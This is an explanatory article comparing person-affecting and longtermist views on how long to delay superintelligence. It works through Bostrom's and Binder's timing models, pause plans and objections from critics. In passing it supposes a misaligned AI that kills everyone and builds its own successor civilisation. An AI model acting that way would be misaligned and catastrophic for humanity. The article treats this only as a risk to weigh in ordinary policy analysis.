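# Compromise on the pace of AI development between person-affecting and longtermist views

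## What are the two views, and why do they disagree about the pace of AI?

Person-affecting and longtermist views are families of moral views that differ on whose interests count. This difference affects how soon they favor building superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human ability across nearly all intellectual work. Such AI might cure most diseases and hold off ageing, but it might also kill everyone. People alive now stand to gain if it is fully deployed early, because many of them will die while they wait. People who might live in later centuries lose little if it comes fifty years late, but they will never live if humanity dies out first. So someone who counts only the living tends to want an earlier date than someone who also counts future people. Both might do better by agreeing on a pace in between than by fighting for their preferred dates.

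### The views and the terms

On a person-affecting view, an outcome is better or worse only if it is better or worse for particular people. If a couple decides not to have a third child, for example, nobody has lost out, because the child never exists. The choice depends only on the interests of the parents and their two existing children. Some versions of the view also count people who will exist whatever anyone does now, but the version at issue in the AI debate counts only people who already exist. This version isn't selfish, because it counts all eight billion people alive today.

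A longtermist view gives great weight to the people who may live in the far future, including those whose existence depends on present choices. Suppose a town has to bury toxic waste, and the cheaper site will start to leak in three hundred years, after everyone now alive has died. Someone who counts only present people would have no objection to the cheaper site, while a longtermist would pay more for a safer one.

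An existential risk is a risk that humanity dies out or permanently loses most of its potential. A nuclear war from which civilisation recovered after two centuries would be about as bad as anything can be for people alive today, but a longtermist might consider it a setback rather than an existential catastrophe.

Much of the recent argument centres on a working paper by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), and people discussing it conflate three policies: slowing, pausing and banning AI development. Slowing means that development continues at a lower rate. Bostrom points out that export restrictions on chips and taxes on data centres would probably have this effect, even where governments adopt them for other reasons. Pausing means that some or all of the work stops for a while. A bounded pause has an end date fixed in advance, and a conditional pause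 begins or ends when stated evidence appears. A ban has no end date. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, call for a global ban that covers advanced AI, the computing infrastructure behind it and research into better algorithms. On Bostrom's reading, even they seem to want superintelligence eventually, after a very long delay. The categories can overlap in practice, and Bostrom worries that a brief pause could become a ban without anyone formally deciding on one.

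### The case for speed

About 170,000 people die every day, or some 62 million a year, most of them from disease and ageing. Bostrom thinks that superintelligence could lead to cures for all diseases and therapies that return old bodies to youthful health. Yudkowsky and Soares say that if anyone builds superintelligence, everyone dies. Bostrom answers that one could as well maintain that "if nobody builds it, everyone dies", only more slowly. Writers on AI risk often compare building superintelligence to Russian roulette, but he prefers to compare it to heart surgery on a patient who may die during the operation but will die of the disease without it. In that case, the sensible questions are how good the surgeon is and whether a better one will be available next year.

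Bostrom's argument depends more on the ratio between two life expectancies than on the daily death toll. He estimates that the average living person has about 40 years left without superintelligence, but would have about 1,400 if medicine could hold everyone's yearly chance of dying at that of a healthy 20-year-old. Anyone who counts only the living would therefore accept a large risk of losing those 40 years for a chance at many centuries. This conclusion depends heavily on how much medicine improves. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the 40, the highest risk worth taking, on Bostrom's simplest comparison between launching now and never launching, would drop from 97% to 33%.

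Barnett (2026), in *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI*, makes the same case with more weight on economics. He expects AI to bring prosperity and many new products as well as medical progress, and he estimates that nearly a billion people whom AI might have saved would die during a ten-year delay. That estimate looks too high. About 170,000 people die each day from all causes, which comes to about 620 million over a decade, more than the population of the European Union, and superintelligence would not prevent all of those deaths immediately.

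### The case for caution

The best-known argument on the other side is also Bostrom's, from twenty-three years earlier. In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) argues that utilitarians, who want the greatest total of well-being, should try to maximise the safety of technological development rather than its pace. Very advanced technology could sustain a vast population of happy people across the reachable universe. He accepts that every year of delay therefore loses an enormous amount of good, but argues that the probability of this future happening at all matters most.

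For example, suppose a good future would last a billion years, with each year worth as much as any other. A year's delay would then lose one billionth of that future's value, while an extra percentage point of extinction risk would reduce its expected value by one hundredth of the total. It would therefore be worth waiting up to ten million years to reduce the risk by one percentage point.

For someone who counts only people alive today, each year of waiting in the same trade carries roughly a one-in-forty chance of dying before the launch and missing the 1,400 years. If the risk at launch is about 20%, a year's wait is worthwhile only if it lowers that risk by roughly two percentage points. A longtermist would accept one point per ten million years. Two people could agree on every technical forecast about AI and still disagree this much.

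### Present people who care about what comes after them

Few people hold either view in its pure form. When Bostrom posted *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* on the forum LessWrong, the AI safety researcher Jan Kulveit objected that a reader can accept the paper's assumption that only present people count without accepting its other assumption, that what counts about them is the length and quality of their lives. Ordinary people also want their children to have happy lives and the world not to end, and they may want to live in a world they understand. Kulveit added that the surgery comparison leaves out the patient's own wishes and has a utilitarian planner decide when to operate.

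Bostrom agreed that people have such preferences. He expected the effects of love for family roughly to cancel, since concern for children and grandchildren makes the best date later and concern for parents and grandparents makes it earlier. He argued that AI could help people understand their world, which is already full of devices that most of them cannot explain. He also argued that a patient can make the final decision and still want somebody to work out the odds. He left the wish that the world not end for a separate analysis of extinction risk.

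I doubt that it can be left there.

A critic might reasonably reply that the cancelling works only among people who are already alive. If a grandmother wants there to be people in the year 2300, no opposing wish for an earlier date cancels hers. The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström makes this complaint in *Full speed ahead!* (2026). He is an existing person who cares about future generations, yet the calculation leaves out his concern. He also guesses how most people would respond if asked what chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 they would accept for the prospect of living to 1,000. He thinks they would not name 95%, 20% or even 1%, but would think the question mad. Although this is only a guess, the burden of proof seems to lie with whoever says that they are confused about what they want.

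How much people care about a future they will not see is in dispute. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, pointed in the same discussion to nuclear waste rules that plan for centuries ahead, and said that practically any politician would call it a catastrophe if everyone became infertile but otherwise lived out a happy life. Another commenter countered with falling birth rates, weak climate policy, and a study by Schubert and colleagues, whose participants did not rate extinction as uniquely bad when asked in the plainest way. Bostrom thinks that governments come closer to serving their current citizens than to neutrality between all possible people. Habryka granted that, but replied that caring less about future people is very different from not caring whether there are any. His argument is stronger, because even modest concern for future people can change the launch date considerably. One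 reader reran Bostrom's model for people willing to give up a tenth of their life expectancy for later generations. With a 20% risk that shrinks by a tenth each year, the launch date moved from 8 months away to 11 years away.

Habryka also objected to the starting point. He argued that the conclusion follows almost automatically from the assumptions that only the living count and that only AI can save them. By the same reasoning, he said, every earlier generation should have staked the species on some slim hope of immortality. This comparison is a little weaker than it seems, because on the figures of 40 and 1,400 years, an all-or-nothing gamble is worth taking only if it has about a 3% chance of success, and no medieval elixir came near that. But the same reasoning would have justified a gamble with a 5% chance, and most people would be appalled to learn that their ancestors had taken it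 on their behalf.

Bostrom's main defence is that the paper examines what the person-affecting stance implies. He would not argue that the stance is correct, or that he endorses it all things considered. It may be one part of a more complicated view, or one group in a "moral parliament", an imagined assembly of rival moral views, and he thinks it worth knowing what that group would support. His earlier papers did the same for the impersonal view, which is even further from how governments decide. This is a fair description of a normal practice in philosophy. Habryka replied that the paper repeatedly presents conditional conclusions as unconditional, as when it calls surgery the appropriate analogy without adding that this holds only for someone who already accepts the person-affecting premise.

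Häggström also raises an objection that does not depend on the calculations. He argues that launching superintelligence would be the most momentous act in history, and he wants a solid majority of the world's population to give informed consent first. Bostrom's paper does not discuss consent. One could demand the same consent for a long delay, since whoever imposes it also decides for other people when they will die.

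### Longtermists who need not wait

The link between longtermism and caution is also loose. Barnett offers two arguments against this link. The first is that experts cannot agree on what a housing policy will do over thirty years, so nobody should accept large and certain harms now for the sake of effects over billions of years. This argument has force against most long-range planning, but it is weaker for extinction, because we can predict with some confidence that if no people are alive next year, there will be none in a thousand years.

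His second argument is that *Astronomical Waste* fits an asteroid, which would leave a dead planet, better than it fits AI. An AI that killed everyone would still exist afterwards, and it might build its own civilisation and spread through the universe. Barnett calls this a catastrophe of replacement. It would be a disaster for the eight billion people it killed, but an impartial longtermist, who does not care what species the inhabitants of the future belong to, could not assume that the astronomical value had been lost. Without that value, only present lives are left to weigh against each other. Barnett would then accept a one-year delay that cut the risk of extinction by ten percentage points, and refuse a ten-year delay that cut it by one. These examples fall on either side of the rate of two points a year that Bostrom's figures imply for the living.

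The argument holds only if the successors' lives have value. Bostrom used the phrase "Disneyland without children" for the feared alternative, a rich civilisation with nobody conscious in it. Barnett thinks this fear gives biology an unearned special status, and adds that a delay helps the far future only if it permanently changes the course of events rather than merely postponing the handover to AI. Charlie Guthmann, replying under Barnett's post, doubted that a misaligned AI would turn the universe's resources into anything he values as well as he would. A longtermist can also care a great deal about what the future contains but be unsure whether that favours delay. Such a longtermist has a weaker reason to wait than *Astronomical Waste* suggests, but still has some reason, because a future that people help to shape seems a better bet than one shaped by the goals of an AI that killed them.

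Waiting is also dangerous, because war, engineered pandemics or other new technologies could end humanity before AGI is launched. In *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, Binder (2021) weighed these dangers against the risk from AI and was surprised at how easily accepting a risk of a few percent could be rational for humanity as a whole. He also found that selfish actors who value their own survival should accept a higher risk. In his model, the longtermist side is therefore still more cautious than the person-affecting side, but it does eventually launch.

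Factual beliefs can reverse which view favors delay. Someone who counts only people alive today, and who thinks an immediate launch would almost certainly kill them, will want to wait if waiting makes the launch safer. A longtermist who shares Barnett's belief that delay adds almost no safety has little reason to wait.

### What a bargain needs

A bargain over pace therefore needs two parties who rank launch dates differently, and holding different moral views does not guarantee that. The grandmother who wants there to be people in 2300 may already agree with a longtermist neighbour about the date, in which case they have nothing to trade. A bargain also needs some dates that both parties prefer to having no deal. Suppose one party wants a launch next year and the other wants it in thirty years. If AI will be launched next year unless they reach a deal, the impatient party already has what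 it wants, and the patient one must find something else to offer. If having no deal means an equal chance of a reckless launch or a permanent ban, both may prefer to spend ten years on safety work before a launch.

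## How long a delay would each view choose on its own?

Suppose that launching superintelligence today would carry a 20% risk of killing everyone, and that further safety work lowers this risk by a tenth each year. On the simplest model, someone who counts only people alive now should wait about eight months, while someone who cares only about whether humanity survives should wait about 29 years. The first figure comes from *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, and the second from putting the same case into Binder's model of deployment risk. Both come from short formulas, so their assumptions are easy to check. The eight-month figure depends heavily on an assumed death rate that is too high for short delays.

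### Launching now or never

Bostrom begins with a choice between launching today and never launching. The average person's 40 remaining years are roughly world life expectancy at birth (73) minus the median age (a little over 30), and a life expectancy of 1,400 years after a successful launch corresponds to a yearly chance of dying of about 0.07%. If a launch kills everyone with probability x, it gives people (1 − x) × 1,400 years on average, so it lengthens expected life when

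x < 1 − 40/1,400 ≈ 97%

If life after the launch were also twice as good as life now, the limit would be 98.6%. These limits apply to the chance that everyone dies. The limit on the chance that the AI has the wrong goals could be higher, because such an AI might leave some people alive.

Never launching is a poor alternative to compare with, though, because a launch can also wait until it is safer.

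### The person-affecting date

To find the best date, Bostrom gives everyone the same constant yearly chance of dying before the launch, m0 = 1/40, or 2.5%, and a much lower one after it, m1 = 1/1,400. The risk at launch starts at p0 and shrinks steadily. If safety work removes 10% of the remaining risk each year, the continuous rate is r = −ln(1 − 0.10), or about 0.105, and the risk after t years is p0·e^(−r·t). The average person's expected remaining years, if the launch comes after t years, are then

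E(t) = (1 − e^(−m0·t))/m0 + e^(−m0·t) · (1 − p0·e^(−r·t))/m1

The first term counts the years people live before the launch. The second multiplies the chance of being alive at the launch by the chance that it goes well and by the 1,400 years that follow.

The best date comes when another year of waiting costs as much as it gains. With the risk at 20%, waiting lowers it at a rate of 2.1 percentage points a year. For someone who stands to live 1,400 years, that adds 29.5 years of expected life, and the year of waiting is itself another year lived. Against this, a 2.5% chance of dying before a launch worth 1,120 expected years costs 28 years. Waiting therefore pays at first. But each year's improvement is a tenth of a smaller risk, so the gain soon drops below the cost. The two are equal when the risk has fallen to

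(m0 − m1)/(m0 + r)

which is 18.6% here. The risk reaches that level after

t* = (1/r) · ln[p0(m0 + r)/(m0 − m1)]

or about eight months. If the risk is already below 18.6%, the formula gives a negative date, and the best choice is to launch at once.

Launching on exactly this date makes little difference. Launching today gives 1,120 expected years, launching on the best date gives about 1,121, and waiting 16 months is no better than launching today.

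Faster safety work can make the best date either later or earlier. With a 50% initial risk, the best choice is to launch at once if progress is 1% a year, wait 9.4 years if it is 10%, and wait just under a year if it is 99%. Very slow progress reduces the risk too little to justify waiting, while very fast progress soon makes further waiting unnecessary. With no progress, r is zero and the formula gives the 97% limit from the launch-or-never case. A reader who recomputed Bostrom's table of best delays found one misprint. For a 95% risk and 1% progress, the table lists 14.3 years, the correct figure for the neighbouring 80% risk, instead of 31.4 years.

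Several readers complained that the figure of 1,400 years looked arbitrary, and Bostrom agreed that he had picked it somewhat arbitrarily to illustrate the point. If people could live for a billion years after the launch, the best wait in the standard example would only shrink from eight months to five. But it would grow to about five years if successful superintelligence gave people 100 years instead of 1,400, and to about eleven years if it gave them 60. The case for haste therefore depends on medicine adding centuries to people's lives.

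Recalculating the wait each year would not postpone the launch forever, a possibility another reader raised because the model always counts whoever is then alive. If the model gives a three-year wait today, it will give a two-year wait next year, because the risk will have fallen in the meantime. The formula amounts to a rule to launch when the risk reaches 18.6%, so applying it again each year does not change the date.

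### A death rate too high for short delays

A constant death rate of 2.5% a year gives the right average of 40 remaining years, but it puts too many deaths in the early years. With eight billion people alive, it implies 200 million deaths in the first year. The actual number is about 62 million, or 0.8%, because most people alive today are far from old age. Only those who die during the wait miss the 1,400 years, so the death rate over the next decade affects the best date much more than the average length of an ordinary life does.

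At any death rate, the best time to launch is when waiting another year loses as much as it gains. Lowering the annual death rate from 2.5% to 0.8% reduces the risk at which to launch from 18.6% to 6.4% and lengthens the best delay from eight months to about eleven years. The people now alive will die at a higher rate as they age, which makes the best delay a little shorter. At 1% a year, it would be about nine years. Someone who accepted everything else in the basic model would therefore wait about a decade.

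That is a much longer delay than the paper's tables suggest, but the person-affecting date is still much earlier than the longtermist one. The standard example keeps Bostrom's constant rate so that its figures match his, and its person-affecting date is best read as being on the early side.

### The longtermist date

Binder's model supplies the longtermist calculation. In this model humanity either reaches safe superintelligence or dies out, and the only aim is to make the first outcome more likely. People who die of ordinary causes while they wait do not count against a delay, provided that others live to see the launch. The cost of waiting is instead b, the yearly risk that some other disaster wipes out humanity first. The chance of success is

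L(t) = e^(−b·t) · (1 − p0·e^(−r·t))

The first factor is the chance that humanity lasts until the launch, and the second is the chance that the launch goes well. Waiting pays for as long as it raises the chance of a good launch by a larger proportion each year than b. The best date comes when the risk has fallen to

b/(b + r)

Binder's worked example sets b at 0.1% a year and safety progress at 10%. The risk at launch should then be about 0.9%, and a risk that starts at 20% takes 29 years to fall to that level.

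This date depends heavily on b, which nobody knows well. If other dangers carried a 1% risk of extinction each year, the longtermist would launch after about eight years, at a risk of 8.7%. At 0.01% a year, they would wait 51 years. But as long as b does not fall towards zero, Binder's longtermist always launches eventually, however dangerous the AI. A constant yearly risk makes extinction certain in the end, so launching with even a poor chance of survival is better than never launching.

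The two rules have almost the same formula. If medicine after the launch abolished death, m1 would be zero, and the person-affecting rule would be to launch at a risk of m0/(m0 + r). This is Binder's rule with a person's yearly chance of dying (2.5% in Bostrom's model) in place of the species' yearly chance of extinction (0.1%).

This also explains why Binder's selfish actors accept more risk. A government that fears a nuclear attack, for example, would put a higher number into the formula and launch sooner. Binder worried that publishing a safety technique could increase the danger by lowering the risk to a level that such an actor accepts but humanity as a whole should not. But publishing does harm only if something would otherwise have stopped that actor from launching. In his model with steady progress, the selfish actor launches anyway once ordinary safety work lowers the risk to a level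 it accepts, so a new technique brings the launch forward without making it riskier.

### The two dates side by side

The table applies both formulas to the standard example. The calculation is original to this reference, since neither Bostrom nor Binder compared the two views in this way.

| Launch after | Risk at launch | Expected years for each living person (E) | Chance that humanity gets safe superintelligence (L) |
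|---|---|---|---|
| No delay | 20.0% | 1,120 | 0.800 |
| 8 months (person-affecting ideal) | 18.6% | 1,121 | 0.813 |
| 5 years | 11.8% | 1,094 | 0.878 |
| 10 years | 7.0% | 1,023 | 0.921 |
| 20 years | 2.4% | 844 | 0.956 |
| 29 years (longtermist ideal) | 0.9% | 692 | 0.962 |

Each side gives up relatively little by moving a short way from its own ideal. Lengthening the delay from the person-affecting ideal of 8 months to 5 years raises the chance of success by more than six percentage points, but each living person loses 27 expected years of life. That is 2.4% of the 1,121 years they could otherwise expect, though it is also two thirds of what the average person can expect to live without superintelligence. Cutting the last nine years from the longtermist's ideal delay would give each living person about 150 more expected years and lower the chance of success by only 0.6 points.

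Changing the initial risk from AI moves both ideal dates by the same amount, so the gap between them stays at 28 years as long as both sides want to wait. With an initial risk of 50%, for example, the person-affecting date is 9.4 years away and the longtermist date is 37.7 years away. With an initial risk of 5%, the person-affecting side launches immediately and the longtermist side waits 16 years.

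The speed of safety work has a much larger effect on the gap. If safety progress is 50% a year, the person-affecting view favors a delay of 2.6 years for a 20% risk and the longtermist view favors 7.1 years, which is a small disagreement. If progress is 1% a year, the person-affecting view favors launching immediately, while the longtermist view calls for waiting 79 years.

### Discounting, better lives and risk aversion

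Bostrom adds several refinements to the basic model, and each moves the person-affecting date. The table gives his results for safety progress of 10% a year.

| Assumptions | Best delay, 20% initial risk | Best delay, 50% initial risk |
|---|---|---|
| Basic model | 8 months | 9.4 years |
| Discounting at 1.5% a year | 1.7 years | 10.4 years |
| Discounting at 3% a year | 2.6 years | 11.3 years |
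| Discounting at 5% a year | 3.8 years | 12.5 years |
| Discounting at 3%, life after launch twice as good | None | 6.7 years |
| The same, with medium risk aversion | 1.1 years | 8.4 years |

Discounting means valuing a year of life less the further off it is. Bostrom discounts only for impatience, since the model already accounts for the chance of dying first. At 3% a year, the life expectancy of 1,400 years is worth about 33 years today, and the ordinary 40 are worth about 18. The longer life is then worth less than twice as much as the ordinary one, instead of 35 times as much, and the highest risk worth taking in the launch-or-never case drops from 97% to 44%. Discounting makes the most difference when the risk is high and safety work is slow. With a 50% risk and 1% progress, the best choice changes from launching at once to waiting 29 years.

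Superintelligence might also make life better as well as longer. If it doubled the quality of life, an immediate launch would again be best in the standard example with 3% discounting. With a large enough improvement, heavier discounting shortens the best wait instead of lengthening it, because impatient people want the better life sooner. With a 50% initial risk and doubled quality, the best wait is 7.7 years at a discount rate of 1.5% and 5.7 years at 5%. But at 3% discounting and 10% progress, people should wait whenever the risk is above 34%, however good life after the launch would be, because a failed launch would deprive them of that life too.

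Few people would accept a coin flip between doubling their remaining lifespan and dying immediately, even though the expected number of life-years is the same either way. Bostrom therefore adds risk aversion. He replaces x years of discounted, quality-weighted life with a utility of x^(1−γ)/(1−γ), so that each extra year adds less than the one before. His middle value for γ, 0.26, comes from studies of how people value length of life. Someone with this value would need at least a 60% chance of winning to take the bet. In the standard example, the best choice changes from launching immediately to waiting 1.1 years, at which point the risk is 17.9%. The best wait is under two months if γ is 0.15 and 1.9 years if γ is 0.35. With a different utility curve, on which relative risk aversion grows with the size of the stake, launching immediately is best again.

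Part of the delay under risk aversion has nothing to do with safety. With a 20% risk and safety progress of only 0.1% a year, the best delay is three days, in which safety work would achieve almost nothing. The curve measures years of life from today and is infinitely steep at zero, so the first few days of remaining life have enormous value.

None of these refinements moves the standard date past four years, so they matter less than using the actual death rate would. In Bostrom's later models, safety progress can also speed up once the AI exists, and the date can depend on test results.

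### Risking extinction for growth

These models value superintelligence mainly for the years of life it adds. A related model in the economist Charles Jones's *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024), which Bostrom summarises, focuses on income. In Jones's model, a utilitarian planner decides how long to run an AI that speeds up economic growth but carries a constant risk of extinction every year it runs. The risk therefore accumulates with use, whereas in Bostrom's model people face it once, at launch, and can reduce it by waiting.

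The answer depends heavily on how quickly extra income loses its value. Earlier work by Hall and Jones helps explain why. As people get richer, another purchase adds less to their lives, while another year of life stays valuable. A planner for a comfortable society should therefore not risk much for more growth. But if the AI also lowers death rates, the planner in Jones's model accepts a much greater total risk. For people who are already well off, medical gains are therefore a better justification for a dangerous launch than higher income.

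Houlden (2024), in *'The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk'*, added the option of pausing deployment to work on safety. An error in the original code for the pause results made it stop at a local optimum, a point better than its neighbours but not the best overall. A correction in August 2025 showed that non-zero pauses are best in some cases.

### One chance of extinction, or many certain deaths

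All of the person-affecting results rest on expected years of life, a measure that treats a 97% chance that everyone dies the same as the certain death of 97% of people. In a footnote, Bostrom allows the risk at launch to stand for the expected share of humanity that dies. One reader therefore imagined a launch that would certainly kill 97% of people and give the other 3% their 1,400 years. The average is 42 years, more than the 40 expected without a launch, so the launch-or-never model ranks this deal above never launching. The reader thought nearly everyone would find it reprehensible. He also argued that Bostrom's gamble with everyone's lives is even worse for anyone who cares at all about future generations, because the survivors in his own example could have descendants.

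Bostrom replied that the launch-or-never model shows only that launching at a risk below 97% raises life expectancy on the given assumptions, and was not meant to show that such a risk is acceptable. His later models take more into account. He added that killing a random part of the population may differ morally from allowing technology to progress, even if the consequences are the same. And although a lottery gives everyone an equal chance, it leaves some people dead and others with centuries of life, which matters to anyone who cares about equal outcomes.

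The reader accepted the first point but noted that launch also happens at high risk in the later models. For example, with a 50% initial risk and 5% progress, launch in the basic timing model comes when the risk is still 32%, although waiting a few more decades would bring it close to zero.

Bostrom's point about equality weakens the claim that the gamble is always worse, since extinction at least treats everyone alike. His distinction between killing and allowing progress is less convincing, because somebody has to decide to launch, knowing the risk. The objection also applies to the standard example, where launching at 18.6% risk scores the same as a policy that would certainly kill about 1.5 billion randomly chosen people and give everyone else the long life.

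The longtermist measure distinguishes between the two but has the opposite fault. The gamble scores 0.813 and the massacre nearly 1, because humanity would almost certainly survive the massacre. A pure longtermist would therefore choose the massacre, which kills 1.5 billion people, over the gamble and even over a launch after 29 years.

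## How much safety does each further year of delay buy?

In the standard example, the first year of delay lowers the risk at launch by 2 percentage points. The tenth year lowers it by about 0.8 points and the twentieth by about a quarter of a point, because each year of safety work removes a tenth of the remaining risk. Background mortality stays constant, with a 2.5% chance of dying in each year of waiting.

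The table compares the two effects for someone who is still alive when the year begins.

| Year of delay | Risk removed (percentage points) | Expected years gained from a safer launch | Expected years lost to ordinary deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 2.0 | 28 | 28 |
| 5th | 1.3 | 18 | 30 |
| 10th | 0.8 | 11 | 32 |
| 20th | 0.3 | 4 | 34 |
| 30th | 0.1 | 1 | 34 |

People also live through the year they spend waiting, which adds about one year to the gains in every row and is why the first year's gains are just enough to offset its losses. The losses rise slowly because those who die waiting lose more when the launch they miss is safer. With the actual death rate of 0.8% a year, the losses would be about a third as large, so they would overtake the gains later.

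The main argument for a bounded pause is that later years of delay reduce the risk much less than early ones. Ten years of delay lower it from 20% to 7%. A second decade lowers it by another 4.5 points and a third by only 1.6, while people go on dying throughout. A longtermist would still want most of those later years, since each adds only a 0.1% chance that some other disaster ends humanity first. But a longtermist values them much less than the early years, so they are the natural ones to give up in a compromise.

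### Why small concessions cost little

Near anyone's best launch date, the benefit of waiting another year almost equals the harm, so moving the date slightly makes almost no difference. The loss grows roughly with the square of the distance from that date. Each living person loses 1.7 expected years of life if the launch comes one year after the person-affecting ideal, a delay of 8 months, 6.4 years if it comes two years after, and 23 if it comes four years after. Even a total delay of five years shortens present people's expected life by only about 2.4%.

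Launching five years before the longtermist ideal of 29 years lowers humanity's chance of success by less than 0.2 percentage points.

Such trades are no longer available towards the middle. Once the delay passes ten years, present people lose about 18 expected years of life for each further year. The losses in these trades are also small only compared with everything the side accepting them stands to gain. To a longtermist, a fifth of a percentage point of humanity's whole future is still an enormous number of lives.

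A LessWrong reader tested how much later the launches in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* would be if people were willing to give up a tenth of their life expectancy. In the standard example, the launch is delayed until 11 years from now. People still have 1,008 expected years of life, and the risk at launch falls to about 6%, a third of what it would have been. Across all the combinations of initial risk and safety progress in Bostrom's basic table, every launch was delayed by at least four years, including those that had been immediate, and many were delayed by 10 to 20.

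If people are willing to give up half of their life expectancy, the delay is at least 28 years in every case. Their life expectancy would still be above 550 years when the initial risk is 20% or less, above 349 years when it is 50%, and above 140 years when it is 80%.

The reader is right that the method is crude and that the sacrifice achieves nothing where safety work makes no progress. The method finds the latest date that a given sacrifice allows, but doesn't account for whether the last few years of delay benefit future generations. In the standard example, giving up half means waiting about 38 years, nine years longer than the longtermist wants. Giving up 38% would reach the longtermist's ideal date. The exercise does show that the person-affecting date is fragile, since someone who cares mostly about present people and only a little about later ones could accept a decade's delay without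 feeling that they had lost the argument.

### A burst of progress once the system exists

The discussion so far has assumed that safety work removes the same share of the remaining risk every year. Bostrom doubts that it would. Until a system is ready to launch, researchers have to work on weaker ones and guess which methods will carry over. Once the system exists, they can run it under tight restrictions, look for ways it fails, and use its abilities to speed up their work. He therefore expects rapid progress at first, then slower progress as researchers use up the easier ideas.

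His later model quantifies this. The table below is based on one of his schedules, which starts with a 20% risk on the day a launch-ready system exists.

| Stage after the system exists | Length | Safety progress per year | Risk at the end of the stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burst | 3.6 months | 70% | 13.9% |
| Fast follow-up | 1 year | 25% | 10.5% |
| Slower work | 5 years | 5% | 8.1% |
| Long tail | No end | 2% | Falls by about 0.15 points a year at first |

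Nearly half the risk disappears in the first 16 months. If the risk instead fell by a steady 10% a year, the same reduction would take about six years.

Bostrom then asks how long present people should pause once they have the system. He uses his discounted, risk-averse measure, so the results are not directly comparable with the standard example. The best pause also depends on how far away the system is, because ordinary safety work continues until it arrives. If that work makes 5% progress a year, the best pauses are as follows.

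| Years until the system exists | Best pause, 20% risk today | Best pause, 50% risk today | Best pause, 80% risk today |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.3 years | 1.3 years | 6.3 years |
| 5 | 9.4 months | 1.3 years | 2.2 years |
| 10 | 3.6 months | 1.3 years | 1.3 years |
| 20 | 3.6 months | 11.1 months | 1.3 years |

Most of these pauses end exactly when a stage ends. Some pause is optimal in 44 of the 56 combinations of Bostrom's eight schedules and seven starting risks, and in 32 of those 44 it ends after 3.6 months, 1.3 years or 6.3 years. Bostrom chose those lengths. If he had made the burst last two years, the best pause for a 20% risk would be close to two years on the basic life-years measure. The model therefore supports pausing for as long as safety progress is fast, but it doesn't predict how long that will last.

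Bostrom also considers what happens if people can bring the system forward. With a 20% risk today, the best plan is to build the system immediately, pause for 16 months and launch, a policy he sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". The launch then comes 3.7 years before the default date if the system was five years away, 8.7 years before it if ten years away, and 18.7 years before it if twenty years away. In the twenty-year case, the best launch date in the model is earlier than the default even with a 99% starting risk, although it is still more than ten years from today.

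This result depends on the model's assumption that the burst removes the same share of the risk whether researchers have had twenty years to prepare or none. I find that hard to accept, because researchers may only be able to learn a great deal from a finished system in four months if people have already spent years working out what to look for.

Bostrom ran these schedules only for present people. A longtermist using the rule from *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, and putting other dangers at 0.1% a year, would want to pause for about 33 years on the schedule in the first of these two tables. Most of the benefit would come early. Humanity's chance of success is 80% with no pause, 89% after 16 months, 91% after 6.3 years and 92% after 33 years. If the pause were extended from 16 months to 6.3 years, the longtermist would gain about two points and each living person would lose about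 110 expected years. If progress is this front-loaded, the two sides still disagree as much about the date, but with far less at stake.

A late pause could also be more dangerous than an early one. Bostrom notes that AI close to superintelligence might spread the ability to make biological weapons or set off a major war. If the death rate doubled once a launch-ready system existed, the best pause in the top left cell of the last table would shrink from 1.3 years to 6.6 months.

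### How long a delay do planners ask for?

People who write plans for slowing AI tend to group them by how much time they would provide. In *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (2025), AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt does this and also ranks the plans by the political will they need. Plan A relies on strong international cooperation and provides ten years for safety work. In Plan B, the US government secures one to three years. In Plan C, the leading company uses its lead of two to nine months for safety work, then quickly hands that work over to AI. In Plan D, a small team inside a company does what it can with limited computing power.

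How much these lead times reduce risk depends on which curve safety progress follows. The next table applies both curves above to the lead times, starting from a 20% risk when a launch-ready system exists. The risks are illustrative and are not Greenblatt's estimates.

| Plan | Time for safety work | Risk with steady 10% progress | Risk with an early burst |
|---|---|---|---|
| C | 2 to 9 months | 19.7% to 18.5% | 16.4% to 12.2% |
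| B | 1 to 3 years | 18.0% to 14.6% | 11.4% to 9.6% |
| A | 10 years | 7.0% | 7.5% |

Both curves reach nearly the same level of safety after ten years, but they differ in how quickly they get there. If safety progress comes in an early burst, a company with a nine-month lead could get more than half of the safety that a ten-year international agreement would provide. It would get only about a ninth if progress is steady, so the agreement would be worth pursuing even if it were politically very difficult.

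Even good estimates of the risk under each of these plans would not settle which curve is right. A world that can organise Plan A has more cooperation, and probably more money and oversight, than a world that can manage only Plan C, so the extra years would not be the only cause of any lower risk under Plan A.

The most detailed proposal of 2026, the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, also settles on ten years. It describes a world in which the American and Chinese governments act to delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Larsen, speaking for the plan in Axios' *First look* (2026), wanted development to take "maybe a decade or so, as opposed to just a single year". The two plans may not be independent support for the number, because both also call it "Plan A", which suggests that their authors have been reading each other's work.

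### Whether anyone could impose a late pause

The case for waiting until the last moment assumes that somebody will be able to stop then, which Bostrom's own discussion gives reasons to doubt. The pause he finds most attractive has the leading developer use up its lead taking extra precautions, because this needs no new regulator and ends automatically when a competitor catches up. But he thinks it is unclear who is ahead now, and puts the lead at a few months at most. If American and Chinese projects were level, neither would have much room to stop alone. He suggests that they might both suspend large training runs for a fixed period, perhaps with inspectors checking that their biggest data centres are idle.

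It is hard to see how two governments would negotiate that in the few months when it mattered most, with each suspecting that the other was about to win. One reader of the paper called the approach "the Tokyo Drift strategy", after the street-racing film, comparing it to a driver who accelerates towards a cliff and pulls the handbrake at the last possible second.

An early agreement has the opposite weakness, since it may exhaust the world's willingness to wait during years that add little safety. *AI 2040* tries to avoid both problems by starting early, pausing for only about a year and then continuing development slowly. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of its authors, describes the aim in 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* as about a decade of slower, more transparent development. Researchers would then have a series of increasingly capable systems to study.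 If the burst of safety progress comes from studying the real system, a gradual approach might spread it over several years instead of concentrating it in the months when stopping is hardest.

### Problems that may need decades

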